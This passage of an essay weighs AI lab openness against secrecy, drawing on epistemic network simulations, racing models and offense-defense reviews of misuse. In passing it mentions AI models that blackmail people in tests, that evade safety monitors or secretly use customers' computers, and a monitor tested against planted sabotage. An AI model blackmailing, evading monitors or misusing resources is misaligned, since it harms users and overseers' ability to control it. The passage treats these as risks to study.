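3. Each researcher gets a random result that depends on the method's true success rate.
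4. Researchers see their own results and those of the people they are connected to, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
5. The steps repeat until everyone uses the old method, after which no new evidence can arrive, or until everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

He ran this 10,000 times for each of several networks. In a ring, researchers see only the results of their two neighbours. A wheel is a ring with one member who is connected to everybody. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. The ring found the better method most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The order for speed was the reverse. Unlucky results spread slowly in a ring, so some researchers continue with the new method and can later convince the rest. Good results also spread slowly, which is why the ring takes longer.

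A wheel might represent a field in which everybody reads the papers of one famous lab. Zollman tested every possible network of up to six researchers to check whether such a central member was the problem. The share of possible connections that existed mattered most, and how unequally they were distributed had no clear effect. In this model, a famous lab is therefore not especially harmful, except that it adds to the total amount of communication.

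*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes a second version of the model, which Zollman published in 2010. The simulated researchers consider every possible success rate from 0 to 1, and their beliefs are beta distributions, curves set by two numbers, α and β. A researcher adds successes to α and failures to β, and estimates the success rate as α/(α + β). Zollman drew the starting values at random between 0 and 4 and ran the simulation for 10,000 rounds. The less connected groups were again more reliable.

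This version also shows how stubbornness can protect a method. Suppose two researchers start with an estimate of 0.5, one with α = β = 2 and the other with α = β = 200. After four successes in ten trials, the first lowers the estimate to 6/14, or 0.43, and the second only to 204/410, or 0.498. If enough researchers are like the second one, everyone can share everything without a single bad batch ending the search. But a field whose members are stubborn and also hear little from each other may take far too long to agree.

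### When the benefit disappears

Zollman had given the two methods nearly equal success rates, 50% and 50.1%. Rosenstock and colleagues reran his simulations with larger differences. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time. It vanished at 52.5% and above, because everyone could tell the methods apart. Larger batches of trials and larger groups also reduced the advantage.

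A more reliable network can also be much slower. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, researchers in the complete network settled on the better method in 99.12% of runs, taking 20 rounds on average. Those in the ring did so in every run but took an average of 1,977 rounds. If a round lasted a month, 20 rounds would take less than two years and 1,977 would take about 165. Few fields would accept such a delay to avoid a less than 1% chance of error. If the old method is the better one, restricting communication has no benefit in Zollman's model, because researchers in every network reach the right answer and those in well-connected networks reach it sooner.

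Limited communication helps when there are few groups, little data in each round and only a small difference between the methods. Frontier AI research can meet all these conditions, since few labs can afford the largest training runs and none can repeat them often. But a small difference is also hardest for a lab to detect alone when it has little data, so withholding data is a strange response. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that researchers share everything, but either demand more evidence before they abandon an approach or keep testing approaches that look slightly worse.

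Rosenstock and colleagues support the second suggestion with a model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. The ring performed better when researchers did this 5% of the time, but the complete network performed better when they did it 35% of the time. Rosenstock and colleagues also cite work by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, in which well-connected groups are better at resisting biased researchers who only want to win others over to their own view. This is relevant to AI because a lab may have a commercial reason to promote its own method, and competitors who share their results can expose an exaggerated claim.

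A real case of harm from wide sharing would be stronger evidence than any of these models, but the best-known example is doubtful. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but his method couldn't detect the relevant kind. Three decades later, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium is the main cause of peptic ulcers, and philosophers have since blamed Palmer's influence for the delay. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) searched the English-language literature of the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial hypothesis by then.

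Researchers had other reasons to doubt that bacteria caused ulcers. They had failed to reproduce early claims about particular bacteria, and surgery to reduce stomach acid appeared to work. Radomski and colleagues also think that other historical examples of harm from too much communication may be hard to find. A lab should therefore check for premature convergence in its own field rather than assume that publishing normally causes it. The ulcer case does suggest a different cause of convergence, familiar in AI, which is that people keep working on the approach that already gives them something usable.

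### Experiments with groups of people

Simulated researchers follow fixed rules, so experiments with people are a useful check. One by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd, described in *Collective minds*, supports limited communication. Groups of six tried to discover virtual chemical compounds at three levels, where the higher levels built on the lower ones. Some groups worked together throughout, while others split into three pairs that exchanged members twice. The split groups got further, probably because each pair developed something different, which newcomers could combine with what they already knew. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* likewise reports that groups which built up knowledge separately made successful combinations that fully connected groups never found.

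Separating the pairs is useful here only because they eventually exchange members. The review *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes models in which an intermediate number of connections works best, because with too many everyone has the same ideas and with too few nobody can combine them.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether fast communication helps. In 2008 Winter Mason, Andy Jones and Robert Goldstone asked people to search a space for areas with high payoffs. According to Rosenstock and colleagues, the less connected groups seemed to do better on the harder searches. But in a later online search experiment, Mason and Duncan Watts found that groups did better when good solutions spread quickly.

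*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) offers an explanation for such contradictions. Well-connected groups do better when people copy the most common solution among their contacts, while poorly connected groups do better when people copy whoever has the highest payoff. Copying the majority slows the spread of a solution, because people wait until several others have adopted it. When people copy the highest payoff, they switch immediately, and everyone in a well-connected group switches to the same solution.

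AI labs often copy the leader, since a new top score on a shared benchmark shows everyone which approach to imitate. In the simulations of *Better than Best*, however, groups whose members adopted a randomly chosen solution that was better than their own could outperform groups whose members always adopted the best one. A lab could do something similar, and help preserve variety, by looking at the second- and third-best published approaches before it switches to the first.

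### The average, the spread and the best result

These studies also disagree partly because they measure success differently. A field can raise its average result while making its best result worse. For example, *Copy or collaborate?*, a 2025 simulation study, compared groups whose members copied each other with groups whose members collaborated, and found that copying raised the average member's payoff while collaboration raised the payoff of the best solution.

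The average matters most when every lab has to rely on its own result. For example, each AI company monitors its own models, so one company's excellent monitor doesn't protect another company's customers. In the ten-lab example, pooling cuts the average share of labs that drop the better method from 26% to 13%, which is a strong reason to share if all ten are about to deploy models.

The best result matters most when one success can serve everybody. If ten groups each try a different way to prove that an algorithm is safe and nine fail, the field still has a proof. The ten separate labs almost always include at least one that keeps the better method, while the pooled labs lose it 13% of the time. But other labs benefit from this variety only if the successful lab eventually publishes. If labs stay secretive, they duplicate work across ten separate searches, and the other labs may never see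 the best result.

The spread of possible outcomes matters when many labs failing together would be much worse than the same number of scattered failures. Ten labs that use ten different monitors will probably have some bad ones. If they all adopt the same monitor, the average may be better, but a model that learns to evade it at one lab could evade it at all the others. An error in one influential paper could likewise affect every monitor that other labs build from it. A lab may therefore reasonably prefer some variety, even if the average monitor is worse.

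Groups can sometimes improve both the average and the best result by changing how they work over time. In a ten-round version of the simulation in *Copy or collaborate?*, members first collaborated and then copied. As long as they collaborated for at least one round, a fully connected group did better on both measures than a group arranged in a line. Collaboration had produced good solutions before anybody copied, and in a fully connected group one round of copying was enough to bring everyone up to the best member's level.

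### When AI agents do the research

All of the experiments above used people or simple simulated agents. AI systems that plan research may also converge because copies of one model start with nearly the same beliefs. In Zollman's first model, nobody ever tests the new method if everyone starts out thinking it has less than a 50% chance of being better. The chance of that happening is 1 in 1,024 for ten researchers who form their beliefs independently, but 1 in 2 for ten copies with the same belief.

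The calculation exaggerates the difference between people and AI agents. Human researchers read the same papers and often have the same teachers, so their beliefs aren't independent either. An agent's choices also vary with its instructions and with chance. But the calculation does show that a lab can't treat ten agents' opinions as independent. A field could also lose variety without any lab publishing anything, if several labs ask the same model which experiments to run next. A lab that uses agents for research can check how varied their ideas are by giving them the same open problem many times and counting the different approaches they propose.

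### Recognising and preventing early convergence

A lab can measure concentration in its field much as Boudreau and Lakhani did in their contest. They calculated an index by squaring the share of programs that used each approach and adding up the squares. The index was 0.10 for the closed group and 0.15 for the open one. If ten labs are spread evenly over five approaches, the index is 0.2. If eight of them use one approach and two use another, it is 0.68. A sharp rise after a single publication is a reason to look more closely, although the contest shows that a group can also converge because it has found the right answer.

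The evidence behind the rise is more informative than the rise itself. Convergence is probably premature if most groups changed direction because of one small result that nobody has reproduced, or if the test that ruled out an alternative couldn't have shown that it worked. Palmer, for example, used a stain that other researchers had warned was unsuitable, in a paper he cited himself. In AI, a similar warning sign is that everyone dismisses an approach because it failed on a much weaker model several years ago. Groups may also have given the favoured approach far more computing power than its rivals, in which case nobody has compared them fairly.

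The easiest remedy is for labs to share results immediately but run more trials before abandoning a method. If the ten labs in the example agreed that none would drop the new method until each had run twenty trials, the chance that they would all wrongly abandon it would fall from 13% to about 7%. With fifty trials each, it would be about 1%. A lab that publishes a discouraging partial result can help by stating how many trials it ran and what success rates are still consistent with the result.

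Funding for rival approaches helps more when the evidence is thin. Suppose that after the ten labs drop the method, a funder pays one group to run another 100 trials, and the other labs return to the method if at least half of those trials succeed. The field would then lose the better method only if both sets of trials were misleading, and the probability of that is 13% of 13%, or less than 2%. The drawback is that the 100 trials are wasted when the method really is worse, and they sometimes revive a bad method. A company has little reason to pay for the trials alone, since its competitors would benefit equally, so the funder is more likely to be a government or a charitable foundation.

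Delayed sharing is a third possibility. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* explains why it can work: many successful ways of organising groups keep solutions varied for a time, either by widening the search or by slowing the spread of solutions. The mixed group in the TopCoder contest gives some idea of the trade-off. Its members worked for a week without access to one another's programs, then for a week with it. They tried 25 approaches, nearly as many as the closed group, and had the highest median score of the three groups, but their best program scored 83, well below the 100 reached by the group that shared from the start.

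A delay protects variety only if other groups are pursuing approaches of their own and are close to learning something from them. Otherwise it just prolongs duplicated work. The lab with the cheap monitor could find out whether other safety teams have such approaches by sending them its planted acts of sabotage straight away and its method three months later. Teams with their own ideas could try them on the same cases before seeing the lab's solution. If no team had an idea it wanted to test, the lab could send the method at once.

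## Weighing what competitors gain

When a lab publishes a method, its competitors can use it earlier than they otherwise would have. To work out how much it loses by publishing, the lab needs to estimate how many months earlier a competitor will get the method, what the method is worth to that competitor each month, and how much of the competitor's gain is a loss to the lab.

### The price of six months

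Suppose a lab discovers a cheaper way to train models. A competitor spends $2 billion a year on training, and the method would cut that by 20%, or $400 million a year. If the competitor would find the method by itself in six months, publishing now saves it about $200 million. If the lab waits six months to publish, the competitor will already have the method and will gain almost nothing from the paper.

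An embargo protects less if nobody knows when the competitor will succeed. Suppose its waiting time is exponential, as in the two-lab example, with an average of six months. After six months, there is still a 37% chance that it hasn't found the method. If it hasn't, it would need another six months on average. Publishing the paper at that point is therefore worth 37% of $200 million, or about $74 million.

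| The lab publishes | Competitor needs exactly six months | Competitor needs six months on average |
|---|---|---|
| Now | $200 million | $200 million |
| After 3 months | $100 million | $121 million |
| After 6 months | Nothing | $74 million |
| After 12 months | Nothing | $27 million |

Another lab can also end the secret by finding the method and publishing it. If four competitors are each six months away on average, and the first to succeed would publish, the secret lasts only six weeks on average. Publishing now would then give a competitor with the same training bill a gain worth about $50 million. The gain is also smaller if the competitor needs time to put a published method to work. If adapting the method takes two months, publication saves the competitor four months instead of six, or $133 million.

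A competitor can gain from a published method without the lab losing anything. If the method cuts the competitor's training costs by 20%, it can train 25% more for the same money, lower its prices, or keep the difference as profit. The lab loses only if customers leave as a result, so it loses nothing when a university uses the method.

The same calculation gives a much smaller figure for the cheap monitor from the earlier hypothetical case. If a competitor spends $20 million a year on monitoring, cutting that cost by nine tenths for six months saves $9 million. If the competitor would otherwise have run no monitor, publication saves it no money but makes its models safer.

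### How long secrets last

Nobody outside the labs can observe how long their secrets last, so people usually measure how quickly one group of models matches another's performance. Epoch AI compares the best closed models with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its analysts took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model must score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average lag of three months.

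For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That is higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

The true lag is probably longer. Epoch AI points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. It also notes that closed labs don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, which compares public and private tests, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show, although its data are imperfect. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The newsletter Interconnects notes that such comparisons run the models in simple, standardised setups, without the coding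 tools that developers train them to use.

A lag in performance shows when competitors reach similar results, but not how they did it. A competitor may have found the same method, found a different one, or bought more computing power. It may also know the method but lack the chips to use it. In comments to investors that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. A four-month lag therefore doesn't mean that a particular secret lasts four months, since the secret could have leaked in a week or still be safe after two years.

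The lag of open-weight models is also weak evidence about secrets between frontier labs, whose models are much closer in capability. In Epoch AI's table from May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all scored between 155 and 160, with overlapping margins of error. A lab with such close competitors should assume they will reach similar results soon, whether or not it publishes.

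People also take methods with them when they change jobs. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that in one week of June 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with Jumper on the protein-structure system AlphaFold, also left for Anthropic. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, announced in August that he was leaving too.

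Albergotti (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that employees of top labs tended to say secrecy doesn't affect progress, because people move between labs so often that the labs might as well publish. Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, disagreed and said the retreat from open research was one of the things slowing AI down. Both could be right about different groups. A researcher who changes jobs brings what they know to one company, usually a large one that can afford to hire them. Universities, small labs and outside evaluators seldom benefit. Secrecy may therefore do the least to delay a lab's strongest competitors, which are the ones the lab wants to delay.

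A competitor can also learn from a lab's product. In distillation, developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one to give it some of the stronger model's abilities. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, senior American officials accused Chinese companies of "stealing" from Claude and ChatGPT in this way. Transformer reports that the administration was considering sanctions, but that nobody knew how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from Moonshot's own ideas. Distillation can copy what a model does without revealing how its makers trained it. Withholding a paper doesn't protect a lab against distillation, because the lab still sells access to the model's outputs.

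### Openness and racing

This section has so far measured a competitor's gain in money, but Bostrom was more concerned about the size of the leader's advantage. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front and the leader will be less far ahead. Bostrom considered a case in which an otherwise finished advanced system needs six more months of work to make it safe. A developer that is a year ahead can stop to do that work and stay in first place, but one that is two months ahead would lose its lead, perhaps to a less careful developer. A small lead also makes it harder to accept safety measures that slow the system down. And the more developers are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will carry on without safeguards.

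*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already described such a race with a simple model. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, so caution slows a team down. The AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster.

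Suppose everyone knows how capable everyone else is, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To draw level, the second team would have to lower its safety to s − Δ, which is also what it could then expect to gain from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It stops trying to overtake when these are equal, so the leader's safety level is

s = Δ/e,

up to a maximum of 1. The leader can therefore afford more safety if its lead is larger or if the teams are less hostile. The following table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

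| Lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |

Halving the lead at full enmity raises the risk from 60% to 80%, which illustrates Bostrom's argument. But if sharing also halves enmity, the risk stays at 60%. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries as a way to reduce enmity, along with building trust and merging projects.

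Their most surprising result is that information about capabilities can be dangerous even if it helps nobody build anything. The next table applies their formulas to e = 1 and μ = 2.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

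When only two teams are racing and neither knows where it stands, cutting corners isn't worth the risk, because neither can tell whether it would win the race by doing so. Once the teams know their positions, a leader with a close competitor takes more risks. A lab that publishes its benchmark scores could therefore intensify a race without revealing any of its methods. Bostrom mentions this result, but also argues that openness about capabilities helps governments and everyone else prepare.

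The percentages follow from the assumptions and don't predict real risks. The model has a single winner, and each team chooses its safety level once. It also assumes that caution always slows a team down, which makes it misleading about safety research. Suppose a published method halves the speed that a team gives up for each unit of safety. The same reasoning then gives s = 2Δ/e, so the same lead supports twice as much safety. A monitor that needs little compute could have this effect, while a more efficient training method would mainly narrow the lead. Bostrom's argument is therefore a reason to withhold capability research from competitors but, in most cases, to share safety research with them.

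### Replies to the racing argument

One reply is that a large lead is dangerous too, because whoever has it could use advanced AI to dominate everyone else. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, who defended OpenAI's original openness by arguing that if everyone has AI, no small group can have "AI superpower". Bostrom agrees that openness makes such a monopoly less likely, but thinks that avoiding one could leave too many independent developers to coordinate on safety.

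Bostrom used a simple model to show how openness helps small groups. In it, building an AI takes three key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each one in time, while a team of ten has a 65% chance. If everything is secret, the team is about 276 times as likely as the lone researcher to find all three. If two of the ideas are public, the team is only 6.5 times as likely to find the last. Openness therefore lowers the risk of a monopoly, but it also adds competitors to the race. Bostrom also noted that if the final idea is all that anyone still lacks, openness makes it more likely that a small group finds it and takes control.

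Another reply is that outsiders notice mistakes. Developers get frequent objective feedback about whether their system is capable, but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Outside researchers may correct this bias, and may also care more about the public benefit. Bostrom thought the argument could favor less openness for a group that was exceptionally careful and altruistic, because openness would let in less conscientious people. He added that most groups will probably see themselves as exceptional even if they are not.

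An embedded evaluator can provide some of this scrutiny without publication, but will probably miss things that hundreds of readers would find.

Companies also have commercial reasons to do research that they can't keep to themselves. One is that doing original research builds "absorptive capacity", the ability to understand and use other people's discoveries. Another is that the inventor of a published idea has a head start while others spend time copying it. A third is that a company may own something that becomes more valuable when the idea spreads, though a lab whose only product is its model does not. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that AI models run on, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said during the dispute over Kimi K3 that "free AI should be great for hardware".

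The usual commercial reason to publish is to attract researchers, but that reason may have weakened. The DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan attributed the 2026 departures to aggressive offers from competitors, frustration at being behind, and the chance to get rich at companies about to go public. In Nolan's account, none of them mentioned limits on publishing. Famous researchers can change jobs without published papers, but young researchers without a reputation may still care a great deal about them.

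### What labs allow their researchers to publish

Google DeepMind's publication policy is the best documented. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* spoke to seven of its current and former research scientists, in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). They said that vetting had become stricter, that "strategic" papers about generative AI were embargoed for six months, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher couldn't imagine the company releasing the 2017 Transformer paper today. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that some papers never appeared.

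If competitors reach similar results within four to seven months, a six-month embargo removes much of what they could gain from a paper. It also lets everyone else read the paper eventually, which makes it far better for the field than permanent secrecy.

DeepMind withheld research for reasons beyond protecting its discoveries. Three former researchers said that the company was also reluctant to publish papers that made Gemini look worse than other models. Such papers could help competitors advertise but wouldn't give them a technique, so protecting secrets can't explain the reluctance. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that the company had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports DeepMind's defence that it remains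 committed to advancing research while balancing strategic and competitive interests.

In January 2026, Hassabis told Albergotti that some things couldn't be "shared quite as openly anymore" because of commercial pressure, which he called a shame but understandable. In August he handed the daily running of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports directly to Google's chief executive. Engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence, while a Google spokesperson said it would keep its research autonomy. Neither statement shows whether the publication rules have changed.

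Other labs' policies are harder to establish. Meta had released the weights of its Llama models, but Epoch AI's table lists Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. One model doesn't show that Meta has given up on open weights. OpenAI, by contrast, released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5. The open model scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5 and 141.6 for o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in January 2025. OpenAI therefore gave away a model roughly as capable as the small one it had been selling six months earlier.

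Former OpenAI staff have given mixed accounts of publishing safety work there. Calvin French-Owen wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. A former policy researcher, speaking anonymously, described a growing number of required approvals and said it was harder to publish a problem without a solution. But a former member of technical staff said the Superalignment team, since disbanded, had mostly been free to publish.

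A prominent Anthropic researcher said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, though not everything was published. Another said in 2025 that researchers were generally very free to publish but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of preparing it. These are a handful of informal accounts, most anonymous and some old. They are good evidence that unpublished safety work exists, but not of how much there is or why it wasn't published.

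### Safety hoarding and its innocent explanations

Most unpublished safety research probably has an innocent explanation and isn't safety hoarding. Writing a paper takes weeks that researchers could spend on the next experiment. Many results are too small or too specific to one model to interest anyone else. Some work, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards, is dangerous to publish.

Labs also have commercial and reputational reasons to keep safety results to themselves. A result may reveal an embarrassing flaw, attract regulators, or be something the company can sell. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude had blackmailed people in tests, and some of the press coverage was hostile. A competitor that had found the same behaviour and kept quiet would have avoided that coverage. Labs will report fewer problems if the public punishes whoever reports one first.

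It is less clear whether a lab gains by keeping safety research private as a selling point. A catastrophe would harm everybody, so a customer has little reason to pay one particular company to make it slightly less likely. But customers do pay for models that don't waste their money or leak their data, and the research that prevents these problems often helps prevent catastrophes too. For example, a model that secretly uses a customer's computers for its own tasks costs that customer money and is also a warning of more serious loss of control. A lab that can prevent this has a commercial advantage and also contributes to everyone's safety.

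Autonomous vehicle companies provide a precedent. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) investigated why these companies are reluctant to share crash data and found that they keep safety knowledge private as a competitive advantage, a barrier researchers had not known about. Shared crash data would help every company find dangerous situations that its own cars haven't met yet, so the public is less safe when each company has to learn from its own accidents.

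Driverless car companies have had more to gain than AI labs from keeping safety methods secret. Buyers and passengers already care whether a car crashes, and regulators can keep a company off the road until it demonstrates safety, so a company that knows more about safety can start selling sooner. AI labs have usually been able to release a model without passing a safety test. If governments introduced one, labs would gain more by keeping their safety methods secret, unless the rules also required labs to share them.

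A rule requiring labs to publish all their safety research would be difficult to enforce because labs could relabel the work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety technique and then helped turn language models into profitable chatbots. Methods for supervising models on tasks that people can't easily check also have both safety and commercial uses. To avoid publishing, a lab could call these methods capability research or do less safety research.

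### Telling caution from commerce

A lab that withholds a paper for safety reasons should behave differently from one that does so for commercial reasons, in ways that outsiders can sometimes check.

A lab that withholds a method because it fears criminals would lose little by showing it to a competitor's safety team under a confidentiality agreement. Such sharing would hurt a lab most if its real concern were competitors, so a refusal is some evidence of a commercial motive, though legal worries could also explain it.

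How much a lab withholds is also evidence of its motive. If the danger lies in one part of a paper, a cautious lab can remove that part and publish the rest. It can also give a reason for each omission, which OpenAI didn't do in its report on GPT-4. An embargo that ends once engineers have repaired a flaw fits a safety motive better than one that ends on the day of a product launch.

Outsiders should also ask whether the lab is giving anything up. If it withholds a description of an ability as too dangerous but sells the ability to the public, it should explain why. It may have a good reason, because it can monitor customers and block harmful requests but can't control what people do with a paper. A lab that delays both the paper and the product is more convincing when it cites danger.

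But a commercial motive doesn't make a safety argument wrong. During the dispute over Kimi K3, the policy writer Dean Ball predicted that the American government would see an advantage in creating "regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. David Sacks asked whether this was a strategy to capture regulators, and accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Ball replied that he was giving his own view, not OpenAI's, and that powerful open-weight models were becoming too serious a threat to national security. Closed labs would certainly profit from restrictions on open-weight models, but the danger of those models depends on what they can do, and people can test that without knowing anyone's motives.

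Selective silence is the hardest sign to detect. Outsiders can't count papers they have never seen, but an embedded evaluator could. If a lab approved 90% of the papers that make its models look good and 40% of those that don't, and both groups carried similar risks of misuse, the difference would be hard to explain as caution. Whenever a lab withholds a paper, it could record what harm it expects, which part of the paper would cause it, and what would change the decision. A year later, the evaluator could compare this record with what the lab and its competitors had since released.

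## Reviewing a result for misuse

Some readers of a published result may want to use it to defraud, spy on or injure others. Before releasing a result, a lab needs to estimate whether it would help these attackers more than it would help defenders. Reviewers can ask, in order, who could misuse the result, what those people lack now, whether they would reach the same result without the lab, what defenders could do with it, and how fast each side can act.

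Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out most of the considerations behind these questions in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They looked only at security and left out benefits such as better science and economic growth. A lab may therefore reasonably publish a result that helps attackers slightly more than defenders, if it is useful enough in other ways. The more severe the possible attack, the more harm publication could cause or prevent.

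### What attackers would gain

Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". A government agency with its own AI researchers may already have the result, while a petty fraudster may not understand the paper.

Which attackers a release helps most depends on what the lab publishes. An original insight most helps skilled groups that would never have had the idea. Code is more useful to less skilled groups, because skilled ones could write it themselves from the paper. Weights most help people who can't afford to train a model. A lab that adds code and weights to a paper therefore also helps less skilled and poorer attackers, who are usually more numerous.

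AI models that can write working code from a published description have probably also widened the range of results that could be misused, though more in some fields than others. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that AI is making scientific ideas very easy to produce while physical experiments remain expensive. If so, many more people can now use a paper about attacking software, but an attacker with a biology paper still needs a laboratory and practical skill.

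Reviewers should next list what each group of attackers lacks. In extreme cases a publication contains everything needed for an attack. More often attackers would also need money, equipment or knowledge that isn't in the paper, and the danger is greatest when the paper supplies the last thing they lack. Defensive work can do this too. The design of a detector, for example, can help people avoid detection, and the questions in a test of hazardous abilities can indicate which knowledge matters. In the earlier hypothetical case, attackers lack a copy of the monitor to practise against. Publishing the weights would give them one, but a paper about the method wouldn't.

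An attacker might also get the result without the lab's help, by discovering it, learning it from other attackers, or reading it in somebody else's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe count only the first two as reasons to worry less about publishing. If every group published because another group soon would, nobody would hold anything back, so they want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. That is a good rule for a field setting its norms, but a single lab still has to estimate when others will publish, because a delay gives little protection if a competitor will soon publish the same result.

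A common mistake is to consider only the most capable attacker. Even if a hostile government could reproduce a result within weeks, publishing it could still help the much larger number of people who couldn't.

### What defenders could do with it

Defenders can learn of a weakness from a publication, or get an idea for a solution. The warning is valuable if the weakness was hidden, but if there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology, defenders already know about it. They may also have thought of the solution already. Large online platforms employ many AI researchers, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that these platforms are often more likely than attackers to discover a relevant insight themselves.

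Defenders then need a solution that works and that people will adopt. Software flaws are the easiest case. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and computers install it automatically. Flaws are also so plentiful that attackers may well find any particular one on their own. Telling the manufacturer first and the public later is therefore usually good for security.

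Other weaknesses are much harder to repair. In 2003 the computer-security researcher Matt Blaze published a flaw in the lock systems that let one master key open every door in an apartment building or office. He knew of no complete remedy except giving up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although he had done roughly what was normal in his own field.

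Publishing a biological finding can be even more harmful. Some viruses have resisted every attempt to make a vaccine, so research that explained how to produce such a virus would do little to help doctors protect people from it. The case for publishing would be stronger if doctors could develop a treatment within a reasonable time. Shevlane and Dafoe also mention nuclear engineering, where a design for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build better shelters.

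### How fast each side can act

A calculation shows why the speed of the repair matters so much. Suppose programmers can repair a software flaw three months after they learn of it, and attackers would take two years on average to find it themselves. Suppose also that a biological finding has no remedy for at least five years, and attackers would take ten years on average to find it. The calculation assumes that the times attackers take are exponentially distributed and that they can use what they know immediately. The table gives the average number of months, out of the next 60, in which attackers have the knowledge and defenders have no remedy.

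| What the lab does | Software flaw | Biological finding |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes now | 3 | 60 |
| Tells defenders now and publishes in three months | 0.2 | 57 |
| Tells nobody | 38 | 13 |

Telling no one about the software flaw is the worst choice, because attackers will eventually find it unrepaired. The biological finding is best not disclosed at all, and a three-month embargo would achieve almost nothing because no remedy would arrive in that time.

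The biological result depends on the assumption that publication wouldn't produce a remedy. If publication attracted enough researchers to find one in two years, people would be exposed for 24 months, which is still worse than the 13 months under silence. But if attackers were only one year from the finding on average, silence would leave people exposed for 48 months, and publishing would be better. Both choices lead to the same exposure when attackers need about four and a half years. Reviewers who can't tell whether attackers are one year or ten years away can't settle the question by argument alone.

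Telling a few trusted defenders privately can help when attackers are close. With attackers one year away, people would be exposed for about 14 months if those defenders found the remedy in two years. If they needed three years, people would be exposed for 25 months, which is no better than publishing. The calculation leaves out leaks, so the lab would also have to trust everyone in the group. It also measures months of exposure rather than the number of victims, so the lab can't use it to judge how much extra caution a finding deserves if a single use could kill a great many people.

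### Whether AI resembles computer security

Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that AI researchers had borrowed many of their arguments for openness from computer security, such as the claim that attackers will find everything anyway. They thought these arguments applied poorly to AI. AI imitates things people do, so its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which can't be patched like software. In 2019, for example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, a useful habit that people won't readily give up.

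Software that detects AI-generated material only partly protects against misuse. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, partly so that others could learn to detect them. When they used their detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the researchers then trained the detector on many of them. A company might also be unable to use a good detector. To catch imitated voices, it would have to monitor private calls, pay for the computing and accept false alarms.

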